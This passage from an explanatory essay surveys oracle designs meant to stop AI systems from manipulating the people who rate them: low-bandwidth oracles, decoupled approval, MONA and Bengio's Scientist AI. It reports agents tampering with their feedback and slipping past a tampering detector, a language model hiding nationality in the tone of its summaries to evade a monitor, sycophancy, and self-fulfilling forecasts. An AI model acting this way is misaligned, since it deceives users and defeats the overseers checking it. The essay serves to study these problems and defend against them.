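The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about the current question. A commenter described a training method that could break this assumption by scrambling the network after every failure and leaving it unchanged after every success. After a long time, the surviving network will probably be one that succeeds on every future question, including by acting in advance to make later success easier. Another commenter answered that most common methods are known to optimise roughly one episode at a time. But a third thought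 that networks that look further ahead might be easier for training to find, even if it doesn't reward them for doing so.

Using several oracles can also defeat the purpose of hiding one answer. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first is predicting a world in which they read the second's answer. The same could happen by accident if rival investors each built a counterfactual oracle and hid their answers at different times. Each oracle would learn from how the market moved after investors read the others' forecasts, so together the oracles could learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them. The owners could prevent this by hiding their answers at the same times, but competitors may not want to coordinate.

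### Limiting what a judge can read

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle lets people read the answer before judging it but restricts what the answer can contain. The designers write a list of answers they consider harmless, perhaps just "yes" and "no", and the oracle picks one. They could also estimate how long a message must be to do damage and allow only shorter ones.

Some very useful answers are short. The smaller factor of 2^67 − 1 fits into 28 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, and anyone can use it to check that the number isn't prime. A low-bandwidth oracle could also tell someone which job to take, but it couldn't deliver the compliment in answer (c). It also couldn't explain its recommendation, so the user would have to take it on trust.

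Because a person reads the answer, this design can handle questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. Suppose a foundation asks which research project to fund. It can fund the oracle's choice and a random project from the same list, compare them later, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. People then make the comparison after reading the answer and acting on it, so the answer can affect their judgment. Judges who know which project the oracle chose may favour it, though the foundation could keep that from them. Even then, an oracle could score well by choosing the project whose team is most likely to charm the judges.

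Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where naming a possibility makes it much more likely, because the oracle would then be deciding the outcome. They also require each reward to depend on a single answer. Otherwise an oracle could give a series of messages that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Two oracles could likewise each supply a harmless half of a dangerous message, if people can only check the halves after combining them.

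### Judging a different answer from the one given

Another way to stop an answer from improving its own rating is to ask people to rate a different one. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a system draws two options independently from the same policy, carries out one, and is trained only on people's approval of the other.

Suppose an informative answer deserves a rating of 6 and a flattering one deserves 4, but reading the flattering answer makes people add 5 to whatever they rate next. If people rate the answer they were given, the flattering answer gets 9 and the informative one gets 6. Now suppose the oracle gives each person one answer, which is equally likely to be flattering or informative, and asks them to rate another. Half of the raters will add 5, whichever answer they rate. Informative answers therefore average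 8.5 and flattering ones 6.5, which preserves the 2-point difference between the ratings they deserve. Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, this kind of training is unaffected by tampering that adds the same amount to every rating.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback depends on the positions of some blocks, so the agent can improve its score by moving them. The table shows how often agents did this and how much true reward they earned.

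| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The separate approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The detector failed because the agent learned to avoid triggering it by moving the blocks a little at a time. An oracle trained against a filter for manipulative language might similarly learn to manipulate users in ways the filter misses. A computer program supplied the approval in these tests, so the results don't show how the method would work if people supplied it.

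The method works less well for an oracle than for an apple collector. A person can judge a proposal to move a block before the block moves, but they have to read an answer to judge it, and by then any flattery has had its effect. Someone could rate a description instead, such as "an answer that praises the user's talent", but any description detailed enough to judge may be nearly as persuasive as the answer. An answer that changes people's standards causes the same problem. If it persuades users that salary doesn't matter, it raises their ratings of similar advice but not of advice to take the better-paid job. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises feedback specifically on itself. Their proof doesn't cover such actions, though they suspect the method would still work if these were rare enough during training.

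### Judging a step before its results

In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address influence that builds up over several steps. An overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the future, without seeing what it leads to. Training makes the system maximise the score of that step alone. The system can still learn long-term plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

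In one experiment, a language model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in this artificial data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the information in its tone. It described an English applicant's finances in a more questioning way than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and then used the difference to decide. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality. But the hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model went on to make. MONA therefore requires that the overseer not know the results.

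An oracle's overseer judges each answer after reading it but before anyone sees its consequences. Like any myopic reward, this removes the incentive to make a user more receptive over several answers, but not the incentive to sway whoever judges the current one. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that this second incentive remains, and they say that the method can't prevent sycophancy in single responses. The job-offer case has only one answer, so the compliment earns as much reward as before.

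This suggests asking for judgments later, once people have seen how things turned out. Liang and colleagues propose reducing sycophancy by showing raters a simulated outcome of the AI's advice. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and reduce sycophancy in other ways, because rewarding outcomes brings back the incentive for long-term schemes. Waiting helps only against influence that wears off, so the choice depends on whether temporary or lasting influence is more likely. Temporary influence seems the greater danger with today's chatbots. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for those of early 2025.

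### A predictor that nobody rates

Yoshua Bengio's group proposes an oracle whose training uses no ratings of its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea as "Scientist AI", a system without goals that could assist researchers and act as a guardrail for other AI systems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe more formally how it should be trained.

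The system estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed body of data. The data label most text as something a person said, rather than as a fact. For example, an online comment that commuting ruins people's lives is recorded as something somebody wrote, and the system has to infer separately whether commuting does ruin people's lives. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will stop the system from imitating people or telling users what they want to hear. Human judgments count only as evidence recorded before training, so the system's answers can't affect them.

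The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favours one version of the system over another because of the effects its answers would have. The system can learn to predict those effects, but training doesn't reward it for them. Armstrong would call this indifference. If people later record what happened after an answer, a new round of training can use the record as evidence, but only on the same terms as any other fact.

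Unlike Armstrong and O'Rourke, Bengio and colleagues want a published forecast to remain the system's best estimate after accounting for the effects of publishing it. For the company in the earlier example, this would mean publishing 10.5 instead of 6. If several forecasts would be self-confirming, separate software chooses between them using rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one least likely to cause harm.

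Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group when untrained systems are grouped by how well they happen to predict. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They don't claim that real mistakes are independent, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

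Misleading one user with one answer requires no such coordination, so the theorem gives little protection against it. The proposal also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would make a specified harm too much more likely than if the system said nothing. Because the designers have to specify the harm, they would still need to define manipulation for the guardrail to block it, and their baseline would be silence.

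The 2026 paper is theoretical and doesn't include a finished method for labelling the data. It also sets aside honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

### How an answer can mislead without any reward for it

An oracle with no incentive to persuade can still be wrong, and its users may grow more confident in its mistakes after trying to check them, as people did with GPT-4's mistakes in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Removing the incentive doesn't change how readers treat a fluent answer. The oracle may also have learned to flatter by imitation.

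Users can mislead themselves through the questions they ask. Someone who wants to leave a well-paid job could ask only about its drawbacks, and an honest oracle would list them accurately. Someone could also choose questions to mislead other people, much as the prosecutor in the court example chose which test to order. A campaigner could ask an honest oracle a thousand questions and publish only the ten answers that helped the campaign. Readers would see only true statements, and the oracle would not have picked any of them to persuade anyone.

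Good incentives therefore make a definition of manipulation less urgent, but developers still need some standard for judging the oracle's answers. An oracle with no reason to flatter might still do it, and developers would have to recognise the flattery to correct it. An approximate standard may be enough for this, because a test that is easy to game is much more useful when the system gains nothing by gaming it.

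Developers also have to avoid bringing the incentive back by accident. Suppose a company trains ten oracles without any ratings, and by chance some turn out more flattering than others. If it then releases the one that trial users like best, it has selected for flattery, just as it would have by training on their ratings. Bengio and colleagues forbid their own developers to choose between versions this way, but they can't stop customers from choosing between companies, and customers may well prefer the oracle that flatters them.
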